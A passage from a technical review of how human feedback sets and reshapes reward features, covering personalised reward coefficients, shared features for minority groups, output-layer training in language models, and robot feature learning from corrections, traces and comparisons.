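| Dataset | Comparisons per new user | One reward for everyone | Personal coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
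| Reddit, 100 comparisons per training user | 50 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| Reddit, 150 comparisons per training user | 50 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 |

Bose and colleagues got these results with a frozen backbone, and each person's reward was still a weighted sum of the same 4,096 features, so those features did contain information about how people differ. Four comparisons could not have set 4,096 coefficients on their own, but other people's comparisons had already narrowed the choice to a few useful combinations. This makes the second explanation for the failed refit, too many dimensions for too few comparisons, more plausible. It isn't conclusive, because the synthetic users cared about things like the share of vowels, which a general reward model is unlikely to represent.

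The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for four comparisons, and larger than the gain from 50 comparisons on Reddit. Accuracy rose as new users supplied more comparisons, so at least some of the gain must come from fitting each user's preferences. The rest could come from features that work better for everyone. Giving each user another user's coefficients would show how much of the gain comes from those features.

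*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tests a third version of the model on people. Learning the coefficients and features together is a non-convex problem, and training from random starting values gave unstable results. The method therefore starts from a singular value decomposition of the table of raters' choices, a standard approximation of a large table by a few underlying factors. For each new user, it selects the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain given the user's answers so far. In the tests, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

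Twenty-eight volunteers then each made 15 comparisons to set their coefficients, followed by 15 choices between a standard answer from GPT-4o and a personalised version. They chose the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The features therefore carried over to real people to some degree, even though they came entirely from users simulated by language models. But the experiment had no condition in which everyone received the same improved answer. If most volunteers liked, say, shorter answers than GPT-4o's, one set of coefficients for all of them would have won too.

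Shenfeld and colleagues used simulated users because their method needs several people's judgements of the same pair, which most public datasets lack. PRISM, for instance, has no such overlap, so they added synthetic judgements to it.

Much of the work from 2026 tries to fit each user better from a few comparisons. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) learn a shared starting point for the coefficients, from which a few gradient steps should fit any user, and give extra weight in training to users who are hard to fit. A good starting point could matter most with fewer than ten comparisons, where the reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues did worse than generic scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for estimating a single value for each coefficient without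 measuring its uncertainty. *PerSPL* (2026) uses the reward model to label more responses for each user and trains on its most confident predictions. This saves the user effort, but it could reinforce a wrong first guess about what they like.

Evaluation with people has advanced less. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several small reward models to predict human ratings of personalised responses, but the predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so the low correlation may partly reflect how hard it is for a third party to judge what suits someone else. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) evaluates reward models that receive a description of the user, so it doesn't test whether a few comparisons can set a person's coefficients.

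### Groups that supply little data

The same structure can serve groups instead of individuals. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) compares this approach with MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that trains a separate reward model for each group and then optimises the language model for the group with the lowest reward. A small minority supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is poor. SharedRep-RLHF adds a shared linear layer, trained on everyone's comparisons, and gives each group its own coefficients on top of it.

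They simulated a majority and a minority on two tasks. For film reviews, the majority wanted concise text, and the minority wanted it to be positive as well. For school mathematics, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority preferred short ones and the minority preferred detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table shows how well the resulting language model satisfied the minority. Using the true rewards would have scored about 0.81 for reviews and 0.42 for mathematics.

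| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On the reviews, sharing features helped at every minority share tested. On mathematics, it helped when the minority's share was at most 10% and did harm from 15%. As with linear transfer and training from scratch, shared features helped most when data were scarce. The exact crossing point means little because the scores for separate models are erratic, falling from 0.239 to 0.137 as the minority's share rises from 1% to 5%.

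Mukherjee and colleagues also claim to prove that every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This can't be true as stated, because a group that supplied no comparisons would have arbitrary coefficients however many the other groups supplied. In Du and colleagues' more plausible bound, pooling data reduces only the part of the error that comes from learning the features.

### Criteria that no rater shared

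All of these methods assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features that can be learned from other people's judgements. In the main experiments of Barreto and colleagues, this is true by construction. New users differ from the raters in which features they like, but everyone's preferences depend on the same 13 features. The researchers also tested a milder mismatch, in which the new users came from a population with different odds of liking each feature. Accuracy fell, but much less than it did for the ordinary reward model.

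A linear combination of features can still capture nonlinear preferences, because the features themselves can be nonlinear. For example, if enough raters like answers of about 200 words, training can create a feature for the distance from 200 words, and a new person with the same taste needs only a coefficient for it. Training is unlikely to create that feature if no rater has this taste.

Suppose a new user listens to answers through a screen reader and dislikes tables, but none of the raters cared whether an answer had one. Two answers that differ only in having a table may then have almost the same features, and this user's comparisons would barely change the coefficients. Or suppose every rater who disliked tables disliked headings equally. The model might then merge the two into one feature, and a user who wants headings without tables could not get them.

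Barreto and colleagues point out that engineers can add handcrafted features to the model, but someone must first notice what is missing. When engineers retrain the features, comparisons from a few raters who use screen readers would probably help more than thousands of extra comparisons from the original group.

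## Updating only the output layer of a language model

A language model writes text one token at a time, whereas a reward model only scores it. For each context (the prompt plus the text written so far), the backbone computes φ, and the next-token probabilities are softmax(Wφ). Here W is the final layer, which has one row of coefficients for each token in the vocabulary. Freezing the backbone and training only W on human feedback would be linear transfer for a language model.

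The features are also used differently here. A reward model's head scores a response after the backbone has processed all of it, while W must predict the next token from φ, which covers only the text before that token.

### Two contexts with similar features

Suppose one user asks whether 97 is prime and another asks whether 91 is. The next token should be "Yes" for 97 and "No" for 91, which is 7 × 13. If the backbone computes the same features φ for both questions, the output layer W produces the same logits Wφ, and so the same probability of "Yes". Changing W can raise or lower that probability, but any change that improves one answer makes the other worse. If both questions are equally common in training, the best W gives the correct answer a probability of 50% on each.

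If the features are similar but not identical, W can separate the two questions, though slowly. Say both feature vectors have length 1, their inner product is 0.6, and the only tokens are "Yes" and "No", which start at 50% each. A training step that rewards "Yes" for 97 adds a multiple of φ(97) to the "Yes" row and subtracts the same amount from the "No" row. If this widens the gap between the two scores by 1 for 97, it also widens it by 0.6 for 91. The probability of "Yes" rises to 73% for 97, but also to 65% for 91, where it should fall. An equally large step that rewards "No" for 91 then brings the probability of "Yes" to 60% for 97 and 40% for 91. After the same two steps, these probabilities would be 73% and 27% if the feature vectors were at right angles, and both would be back at 50% if the vectors were identical.

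In general, changing W to adjust the scores in context a also changes the scores in context b, in proportion to φ(a)·φ(b). Human feedback that trains a model to begin its answers to dangerous questions with "Sorry" will therefore also make "Sorry" more likely after harmless questions with similar features, unless other training examples counteract this.

Language models often use one matrix both as the output layer W and as the table that turns input tokens into vectors. Training W then also changes the backbone's input, and therefore φ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this sharing as the norm in modern language models, although many of the larger ones keep two separate matrices.

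### Tokens that the comparisons never contained

DPO learns from comparisons through an implicit reward,

β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before training, and β is a constant. A response scores highly if training has made it much more probable. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this score with that of an ordinary reward head on the same language model.

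When the backbone is frozen and each response is a single token, training the output matrix W provably doesn't help a language model rank tokens that were absent from the training comparisons. For example, if every comparison prefers "Yes" to "No", only the rows of W for those two tokens change. The rows for "Sure" and "Nope" stay the same, so their implicit rewards are tied. Accuracy on unseen tokens is therefore exactly 50%, however good the features are and however long training lasts. A reward head can do better because the backbone processes "Sure" before the head scores it, and may give it much the same features as "Yes".

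Longer responses share many tokens, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Razin and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they trained every layer. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected responses were four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the reward heads were still 100% accurate, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to about 2%.

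That is far worse than guessing. Tokens compete for probability, so making one way of agreeing more likely can make other plausible ways of agreeing less likely at the same position. This also happened when the backbone was trained, so frozen features are not the only cause. But the setup was extreme, with only eight responses in the training set. On UltraFeedback, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, reward heads did better on paraphrased and translated responses, while implicit rewards did as well or better on unfamiliar subjects such as mathematics and code.

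A model with a good implicit reward can also fail to write good responses. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to prefer routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. The model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly but did not generate a single correct route. The implicit reward measures how much training has raised a response's probability, and a correct route's probability can rise a lot while remaining too low for the model to produce it.

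### Why similar features raise confidence

In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Akiyoshi Tomihari analyses what a reinforcement learning step on one context does to the others. Suppose the model samples a token in context a and receives a reward for the response. To a close approximation, the scores of all tokens in context b change by

step size × reward × [(φ(a)·φ(b)) I + W J(b) J(a)ᵀ Wᵀ] d

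Here I is the identity matrix, and J describes how the features in a context respond to small changes in the backbone's weights. The list d has one entry per token, which is 1 − p for the sampled token and −p for every other token, where p is that token's probability in context a.

The first term in the brackets, which Tomihari calls the representation component, comes from changing W. It is the spreading effect from the example of 97 and 91. The second term, the gradient component, comes from changing the backbone, so only the first term remains if the backbone is frozen.

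That term multiplies every entry of d by the same number, so it cannot adjust "Yes" and "No" differently depending on the question. As long as the inner product and the reward are positive, the token sampled in context a also receives the largest increase in context b, whatever b is about. Since the model usually samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability, rewarding them tends to make it more confident.

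How much this matters depends on how alike the features are. Tomihari measured their cosine similarity (the inner product after rescaling each list to length 1) for 500 prompts. The mean was 0.606 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 for Qwen2.5-3B, and the lowest values were 0.247 and 0.042. Updates to W would therefore spread widely, as in the example with 0.6. However, Tomihari took the features at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything. Every prompt ends with the same formatting, which may make the features more alike there than in the middle of an answer.

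The model did become more confident in his experiments. He first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on demonstrations, then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. The rewards came from a published reward model, not from people. The entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell in every epoch (a pass through the training data), and the responses became more alike. After one epoch on data split by reward, the entropy was 1.52 for the high-reward group and 2.44 for the low-reward group.

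GRPO rewards a response relative to the others for the same prompt, so below-average responses receive negative rewards. For these responses, the representation component lowers the sampled token's score instead of raising it. Tomihari's argument does not establish which effect is larger over a whole training run. His experiments also let the backbone change, so they don't isolate the contribution of W.

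### Training the output layer first

Tomihari also tracked how quickly each group of weights approached its final values. He divided the distance the group had moved so far from its supervised values by the distance it had moved by the end of training. W approached its final values faster than the transformer layers or the input embeddings did.

This measure shows when a part changes, but not how much, and a part can finish early because it changes little overall. The average size of the rows of W was 0.9892 both before and after GRPO. W may still have changed, since rows can change direction without changing size, but there is no evidence here that early changes to W produced most of GRPO's effect.

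Tomihari interprets the result differently. Because the gradient component contains W, he expects a better W to make later updates to the backbone more useful. He therefore proposes classifier-first reinforcement learning, which trains W alone for one epoch and then trains all the parameters together.

The first stage, which trained only the output layer, brought little improvement in reward. The gains came in the second stage, once the backbone could change, and were largest in that stage's first epoch. From then on, the two-stage method had an early lead over ordinary reinforcement learning, with both GRPO and RLOO, a related algorithm. So training only the output layer was not enough in the one experiment that tried it on a language model with reinforcement learning.

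The test was weak, though. The first stage lasted a single epoch with a learning rate of 0.0000001. The second stage improved quickly at the same rate, but a rate that works for a whole network can still be too low for one layer. The two-stage method's lead is also hard to interpret, because its first stage gives it one more epoch of training than the ordinary method. The same reward model supplied the training signal and measured the improvement, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the results.

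Training W first resembles the head-first supervised training described earlier, but it seems to work for another reason. Head-first training protects the backbone from a new head's random coefficients, but a language model's W has already been pretrained with the backbone. Tomihari found that training W first did not reduce how much the features changed later. It also left the coefficients almost the same size, with the average row size going from 0.9892 to 0.9893, whereas head-first training enlarges them in the supervised case.

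The rows that changed most did differ. With ordinary GRPO, the top five included "bringing", "Several" and "Conduct". When W trained alone, they included the marker that ends a text, the newline, "Supplementary" and "Ibid". Tomihari concludes that the first stage adjusts structure and formatting more than content. Five tokens are thin evidence, but the pattern makes sense. Raising the end marker's coefficients shortens answers in nearly every context, and a change like that can spread widely without harm. It is harder for W to make "Yes" more likely for 97 and less likely for 91.

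He has not shown that the changed rows cause the faster learning. He could test this by starting ordinary reinforcement learning from a W with random changes of the same size.

### Where preference training acts

*Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) points out that in preference training, researchers usually update all trainable layers without examining how the changes are distributed among them. A few studies have looked at this, and they disagree about which layers matter.

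The most direct approach is to train some layers and freeze the rest. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, using DPO on Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning. They also tried training only a copy of the first transformer layer, inserted at the start of the network and set up so that it initially changed nothing. The table shows percentage win rates on two automatic tests of chat responses. The AlpacaEval 2 rates are corrected for length.

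| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 3.6 |
| Last transformer layer | 4.03 | 8.2 |
| Last three | 4.05 | 10.4 |
| First transformer layer | 14.94 | 24.8 |
| First three | 16.38 | 25.3 |
| One added layer at the start | 20.45 | 24.4 |
| All layers | 20.16 | 26.2 |

Training the last three layers helped little, even though those layers, unlike the output matrix W, can compute new features. On MT-Bench, it lowered the score below that of the supervised model. Training the first layer gave most of the benefit of training all the layers.

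The result with the added layer is the most relevant to what W contributes. The model learned from comparisons while every original weight, including W, stayed fixed, and it still did about as well as with full DPO. The result was similar for three other models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) describes the same kind of training, with the output layer explicitly frozen.

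The gap between first and last layers may be smaller than it appears in the table. Zhu, Xie and colleagues tested both with only one learning rate, 0.000005, and the last layers might have done better with a different one. Results can depend heavily on this choice. When they trained all the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12% at that rate and 25% at a tenth of it.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training, covering ten pairs of models and seven algorithms, including DPO and GRPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed measurably, and those that did change were spread across almost all the layers. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

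Some of the weights that seem unchanged may have changed too little to register. The models store each weight to two or three significant digits, so near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.0001 apart, and smaller changes can be lost in rounding. But the researchers also repeated the training for two algorithms with those weights frozen. The resulting models were nearly identical to the originals and did slightly better on average in tests, so the lost changes can't have mattered much.

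Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues infer that reproducing a fully trained model requires updating every layer. That may be true of its exact behaviour, but the results for the single added layer suggest that a model can reach similar scores without updating every layer. Some of the weight changes made during ordinary training may therefore not be needed to reach those scores.

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compares hidden states instead of weights and traces the effect of preference training to the middle of the network. Chaudhury ran the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 human comparisons of responses. One layer at a time, he replaced the base model's hidden states with the tuned model's and measured how much more the base model then favoured the preferred response. Replacing the middle layers' states had the largest effects. He also used a regression with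 an ℓ1 penalty to predict the effect from how far the two models' hidden states differed in each of the 16 layers. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient.

This is weak evidence for a single location. The coefficient is −0.18, so a larger difference at layer 8 went with a *smaller* effect. Neighbouring layers are also usually correlated, and an ℓ1 penalty can keep one of several correlated predictors almost arbitrarily and drop the others. The weak effects in the late layers are puzzling. Replacing all of the last layer's hidden states would give the base model's W the tuned model's finished features, so this should carry over almost everything that training had changed below W. The instruction-tuned model had also received supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preferences. Chaudhury notes that he tested only one pair of models on a small part of one dataset.

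In models that process both images and text, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) locates the important changes in the middle and late layers. Freezing the late layers during reinforcement learning removed the gains in visual reasoning, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models. This finding seems to conflict with the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where the first layer was enough for most of the gain, but answering in a style that people like may need different changes from reasoning about an image.

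Changing an early layer also changes the input to every later layer, so training different sets of layers may produce the same behaviour. None of these layer studies trained W alone, so Tomihari's single epoch of training is still the only direct test here. A fairer test would tune the learning rate for W and continue training until the reward stopped rising.

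## Finding a missing feature and teaching it

Nobody can list the features that reach a language model's final layer, so it is hard to tell which feature a new preference needs but the model lacks. This is easier with many robots, because an engineer writes a handful of features by hand and people's feedback sets their weights. If no weights explain the feedback, one can check the list to see what is missing. Robotics researchers have therefore treated reweighting old features and learning new ones as separate steps, often with a different kind of human input for each.

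### Pushing the arm to change a weight

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes the usual starting point. The reward of a state s is w·φ(s), where the designer supplies the features φ and the robot learns the weights w. The reward of a movement is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of the features over all its states. For example, a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table might have two features, the cup's height above the table and its closeness to a laptop.

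A person who dislikes the path can push the arm while it moves. The robot estimates the path that the push implies and changes w by a small multiple of

Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)

If the push lowers the cup without bringing it closer to the laptop, only the weight on height falls, and the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the movement. If the person instead compared the two paths and preferred the corrected one to the planned one, w would move in the same direction.

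Suppose the person twists the gripper to hold the cup upright. The robot has no feature for tilt, but the twist also lowers the arm a little, so the update changes the weight on height, even though the person was happy with the height. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows a case like this in which repeated corrections made the robot's path oscillate.

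### Noticing that no weighting fits

Their remedy is to estimate how well any weighting of the features explains what the person did. They assume that someone demonstrating a task chooses a path with probability proportional to

e^(β w·Φ(path))

where w has length 1. If β is zero, the choice looks random to the robot, and if β is large, the person nearly always picks the best path. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with w and treat it as the robot's confidence in its features. If even the best w needs a low β, something may be missing.

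In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of w also reflects confidence. A missing feature keeps w small, but so does a careless judge, so low confidence alone can't distinguish a missing feature from noisy feedback.

For a push on the arm, the estimate is

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight people put on saving effort. Suppose the only feature is height, and only downward force changes it. A push with 4 units of force downwards and 1 sideways has |u|² = 17, while the gentlest equivalent has |u*|² = 16, a difference of 1. A push with 1 unit downwards and 4 sideways is just as strong, but most of its effort goes into something the robot has no feature for, so the difference is 16 and the robot's confidence is 16 times lower.

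Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on demonstrations from 12 people, who guided a robot arm by hand. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people were asked to keep a cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. When they were asked to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, confidence was low for every weighting.

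The method can also fail to detect a missing feature. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop mattered. This is the same problem as with length and accuracy. The robot's confidence was low for paths that avoided only the body, so more varied demonstrations helped.

Confidence could also be low when the robot already had the relevant feature, as it did with distance from the table. The feature's formula added up the distance over the whole path, so the best path dropped straight to the table and stayed there. People lowered the cup gradually, and one demonstration often wasn't enough to identify the right weights, although all 12 together were. Low confidence can therefore mean that a feature is missing or has the wrong formula, or that the person is imprecise.

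In a second study, 12 people corrected the robot while it moved, and the robot made smaller updates when its confidence was low. This brought its final path significantly closer to the intended one than ordinary updates did when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and the two methods did equally well when it had the feature. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes but did not rate the task as completed any better, which makes sense because the robot had only learned to disregard feedback it could not use.

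Detecting a missing feature this way would be much harder with a language model's reward head. The robot had only three features, and Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer set can explain more inputs by accident. A reward head usually has enough features to fit every judgement when there are few comparisons, so confidence would be high whether or not a feature was missing.

### Feature traces

Once the robot has detected that a feature is missing, a person has to supply it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced a form of human input called a feature trace. To teach closeness to the laptop, a person holds the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it steadily away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature's value should fall all the way along the trace. The person then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

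A small neural network learns the feature from the order of the states. For any two states s and s' in a trace, with s earlier, the training loss is low if the network gives a high value to

σ(φ(s) − φ(s'))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the feature in place of the reward. A second term in the loss pushes the feature towards one value at the start of every trace and another at the end. Without it, the network could order the points within each trace correctly but give different values to the same distance in different directions.

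One trace supplies many ordered pairs of states. The average trace had 31 or 39 states, depending on the version of the paper, and 31 states make 465 pairs. These pairs are not all independent judgements, because the order of neighbouring states implies the rest, but a comparison of two whole movements supplies only one judgement.

The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and updates that weight using the earlier correction that it could not explain. The person therefore provides traces to teach the feature and a push to adjust its weight.

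The researchers first checked the features themselves, using a seven-joint arm and an expert teacher. The network's input was up to 27 numbers giving the positions of the joints and objects. With four traces, the network learned height above the table or closeness to the laptop well. A more complicated feature penalised being above either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. It needed more traces, and even then the network learned only its general shape.

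They then compared the whole method with learning from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third: closeness to the laptop, height above the table, or closeness to the person. The baseline also received the two known features, and it trained a deep network to find a reward under which the demonstrations would be likely choices. The method learned from up to ten traces and the baseline from up to ten full demonstrations. The demonstrations averaged 61 states each, more than the traces.

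The rewards learned with traces were closer to the true ones than the baseline's at every amount of data, and they improved steadily as more traces were added. The baseline showed no such trend. The robot's paths between new start and end points were also better with the taught feature.

Bobu and colleagues offer several reasons. A demonstration shows the combined effect of everything the person cares about, so the robot has to learn the features and their weights together. A demonstration also mostly visits good states, while a trace starts in a bad one. And a trace orders individual states, while a demonstration is evidence about the path as a whole. The experiment includes all of these differences at once, so it doesn't show which matters most.

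Twelve people with technical backgrounds but no experience of the method then taught the same three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones, and the resulting rewards beat the baseline, even though the baseline's demonstrations came from an expert using the real arm. However, an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights, and the researchers told participants which feature to teach. The study did not test whether a dissatisfied user can work out which feature is missing and then teach it. Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to give a trace for something as abstract as comfort.

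### Learning the feature from comparisons

A person may not need to name the missing feature. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) learned one from ordinary comparisons of simulated driving. They started with a reward that had four hand-written features, for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of manoeuvres, and these comparisons were first used to set the weights of the four features. A small network then learned a fifth feature from the same comparisons while the weights continued to adjust.

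The network had about 600 parameters and trained on only 70 of each driver's comparisons. The other 30 were used to choose the best five of 40 training runs. On 75 new pairs, the extra feature improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. Gains for that many drivers are unlikely to be due to chance, though a small gain for one driver could easily be.

Drivers whose choices the four features already predicted well tended to gain least from the new feature, with one exception, the driver for whom the four worked best. This tendency is what one would expect if the new feature supplied something the old ones lacked. With only the old features, the best path also looked almost the same for nearly every driver. Adding the new one produced visibly different paths, though the drivers did not say whether they preferred their own.

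Much of what the network learned overlapped with the hand-written features. For one driver, the new feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road. The hand-written heading feature already rewarded this, but it used the sine of the angle, which falls off slowly near the peak. Changing the feature's weight can't make that peak narrower, so the comparisons had in effect replaced a poor formula.

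The network's inputs also limited what the comparisons could teach. It received the distance between the two cars but not which one was in front, so it assigned equal value to positions ahead and behind, and better comparisons could not have changed that. When Katz and colleagues added an input that helped distinguish the two, the feature for the same driver showed a preference for being in front.

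The algorithm also chose the pairs using only the four hand-written features, so they were not designed to reveal missing ones. Katz and colleagues suggest alternating between learning the feature and choosing new comparisons. Even so, a person who could say only which manoeuvre they preferred gave enough information to improve the features.

### Comparisons for a robot's camera

When a robot sees through a camera, an engineer can't easily write the features by hand. A common approach is to train a reward model on top of a vision encoder, a network pretrained to turn images into lists of numbers. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* that this needed too many comparisons. In their hardware experiments, collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

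An alternative, representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL), uses all the comparisons to train the representation. A person ranks three videos of the robot. If the order is A, B, C, training adjusts the features so that B is closer to A than C is. To measure the distance between two videos, RAPL matches the frames of one with frames of the other so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible, a calculation known as optimal transport.

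The reward then needs no further comparisons, because the robot scores highly when its frames match those of a video of someone doing the task well. *What Matters to You?* (2023), an earlier version of the work, gives reducing human feedback as the reason for this design. In the simulations, the robot used ten such demonstrations and matched each attempt with the closest one. The comparisons train the features and the labelled data defines the reward, which is the reverse of the arrangement described at the start of this report.

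In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. A harder version added clutter that the simulated person giving feedback did not care about. The table shows the correlation between each learned reward and the true one over the course of 100 videos. For the last column, the comparisons used videos of one robot arm, and the rewards were tested on videos of another. RAPL and the ordinary reward model learned from the same 150 rankings.

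| Reward | Pushing together | With clutter | Different arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Video matching, ImageNet features | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Video matching, features from everyday videos (R3M) | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Video matching, features retrained on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The last three rows use the same kind of reward as RAPL, but their features weren't trained on human preferences. Matching videos is therefore not enough by itself, so the comparisons must have improved the features. Policies trained with RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as policies trained with the true reward, while the baselines rarely exceeded 10%. With only 25 rankings, RAPL reached about 45%.

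The comparison with the ordinary reward model is harder to interpret because RAPL learned differently and also had the ten demonstrations, which the ordinary model did not use. Doubling the ordinary model's rankings to 300 improved its policy only slightly, which suggests that the amount of feedback was not its main problem. Scoring videos by matching them to the demonstrations, using the ordinary model's learned features, would show how much of RAPL's advantage comes from the demonstrations.

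For both methods in these simulations, training the encoder meant training only its last linear layer, which produces 32 numbers, while the layers below it stayed frozen. RAPL's features were therefore 32 new weighted sums of features that the encoder already had, much like the shared features in *LoRe*. The experiment shows that comparisons can pick out the useful part of a large representation, but not that they can create features that the lower layers lack.

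For the tests on a real robot arm, Tian and colleagues trained the representation on just 20 human rankings. They used the resulting reward to rank many more of the robot's movements automatically, then used DPO to adjust the policy with these synthetic rankings. In one task, the robot learned to pick up a bag of crisps by its edges to avoid crushing them. Across three tasks, the team reports needing a fifth as much real human preference data. This reduction applies to human rankings, not to the total number used in training. The automatic rankings can only reflect preferences that were evident in the first 20.

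### Features that depend on the situation

A robot can have every relevant quantity and still lack the feature it needs. Suppose a full cup should stay well away from a laptop, but an empty one can pass over it. The robot's features are closeness to the laptop and how full the cup is. Fullness is the same for every path a given cup could take, so it cancels out when paths are compared, and the best path is the same whether the cup is full or empty. The robot needs a feature that combines the two, such as closeness multiplied by fullness.

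*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) represents this kind of dependence explicitly with calibrated features, which are ordinary features, such as distance from a person, whose strength changes with the context. The experiments vary the weight of a block, the fullness of a cup and the sharpness of a utensil. The robot first learns the calibrated features, then learns rewards that combine them.

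The baselines instead learn one representation from 1, 10, 25 or 50 training preferences together. The single-preference version weights all the features equally, so by the earlier theory of task diversity it should be a poor source for learning a representation. The tests include combinations that were not in training, where separately learned features should be most useful. The experiments simulate people using formulas for how context changes each feature. This makes it possible to measure accuracy exactly, but it can't show whether real preferences divide into separate features in the same way.

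### Labels, sensors and demonstrations

In all of these methods, human feedback changes the features as well as their weights. Whether the input isolates what the robot lacks seems to matter more than whether it is called feedback or labelled data. In a trace, the person deliberately varies one feature, while a comparison of two whole movements mixes all of them. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) applies the same idea to comparisons, on the hypothesis that splitting a preference between two objects into preferences about their features makes reward models more effective. The paper acknowledges that some preferences can't be split this way.

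There is still a good case for labelled data. In the trace experiments, the true features were formulas, such as the horizontal distance to a known laptop position. The researchers used these formulas to calculate the correct values for 10,000 test states. A robot that can measure a feature could calculate the same labels for its own training with almost no effort, and would not need traces. Traces should be most useful for features that people recognise but sensors can't measure. These experiments did not test such features.

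In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) consider asking people directly for the feature's numerical values. They reject this because the robot would need a great many labels and people are unreliable at giving precise ones. Their reasons are plausible, but they did not test this approach against their own.

Numerical ratings also show how much a feature changes along a trace, which an order doesn't. Suppose closeness to the laptop is 1 directly above it, 0.5 at 15 centimetres and 0 at 30. The square of closeness falls along the same traces, but at 15 centimetres it is 0.25. With the same weight, a robot that had learned the square would count passing at that distance as half as bad, and might accept it in exchange for a lower path. Even a perfectly ordered trace can't distinguish the two versions, so which one the robot learns depends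 on the training procedure. For their most complicated feature, Bobu and colleagues asked the teacher to rate the start and end of some traces, so a few numbers can usefully supplement an order.

Demonstrations did better in some of the later experiments than in the first ones. In these later experiments, the robot started with no features, and the teacher had to supply one, two or three. The trace method received up to ten traces per feature and one to three demonstrations to set the weights, while the demonstration baseline received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. With a single simple feature, height above the table, the baseline eventually learned a good reward, and its paths were as good as the trace method's. With two or three features and an expert teacher, the trace method did better.

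When novices taught all the features in the simulator, the traces no longer gave a reliable advantage, presumably because the errors in several noisy features added up. Bobu and colleagues point out that the comparison favoured the baseline, which again had expert demonstrations from the real arm. Even so, the evidence for traces is strongest when the robot lacks only one feature.

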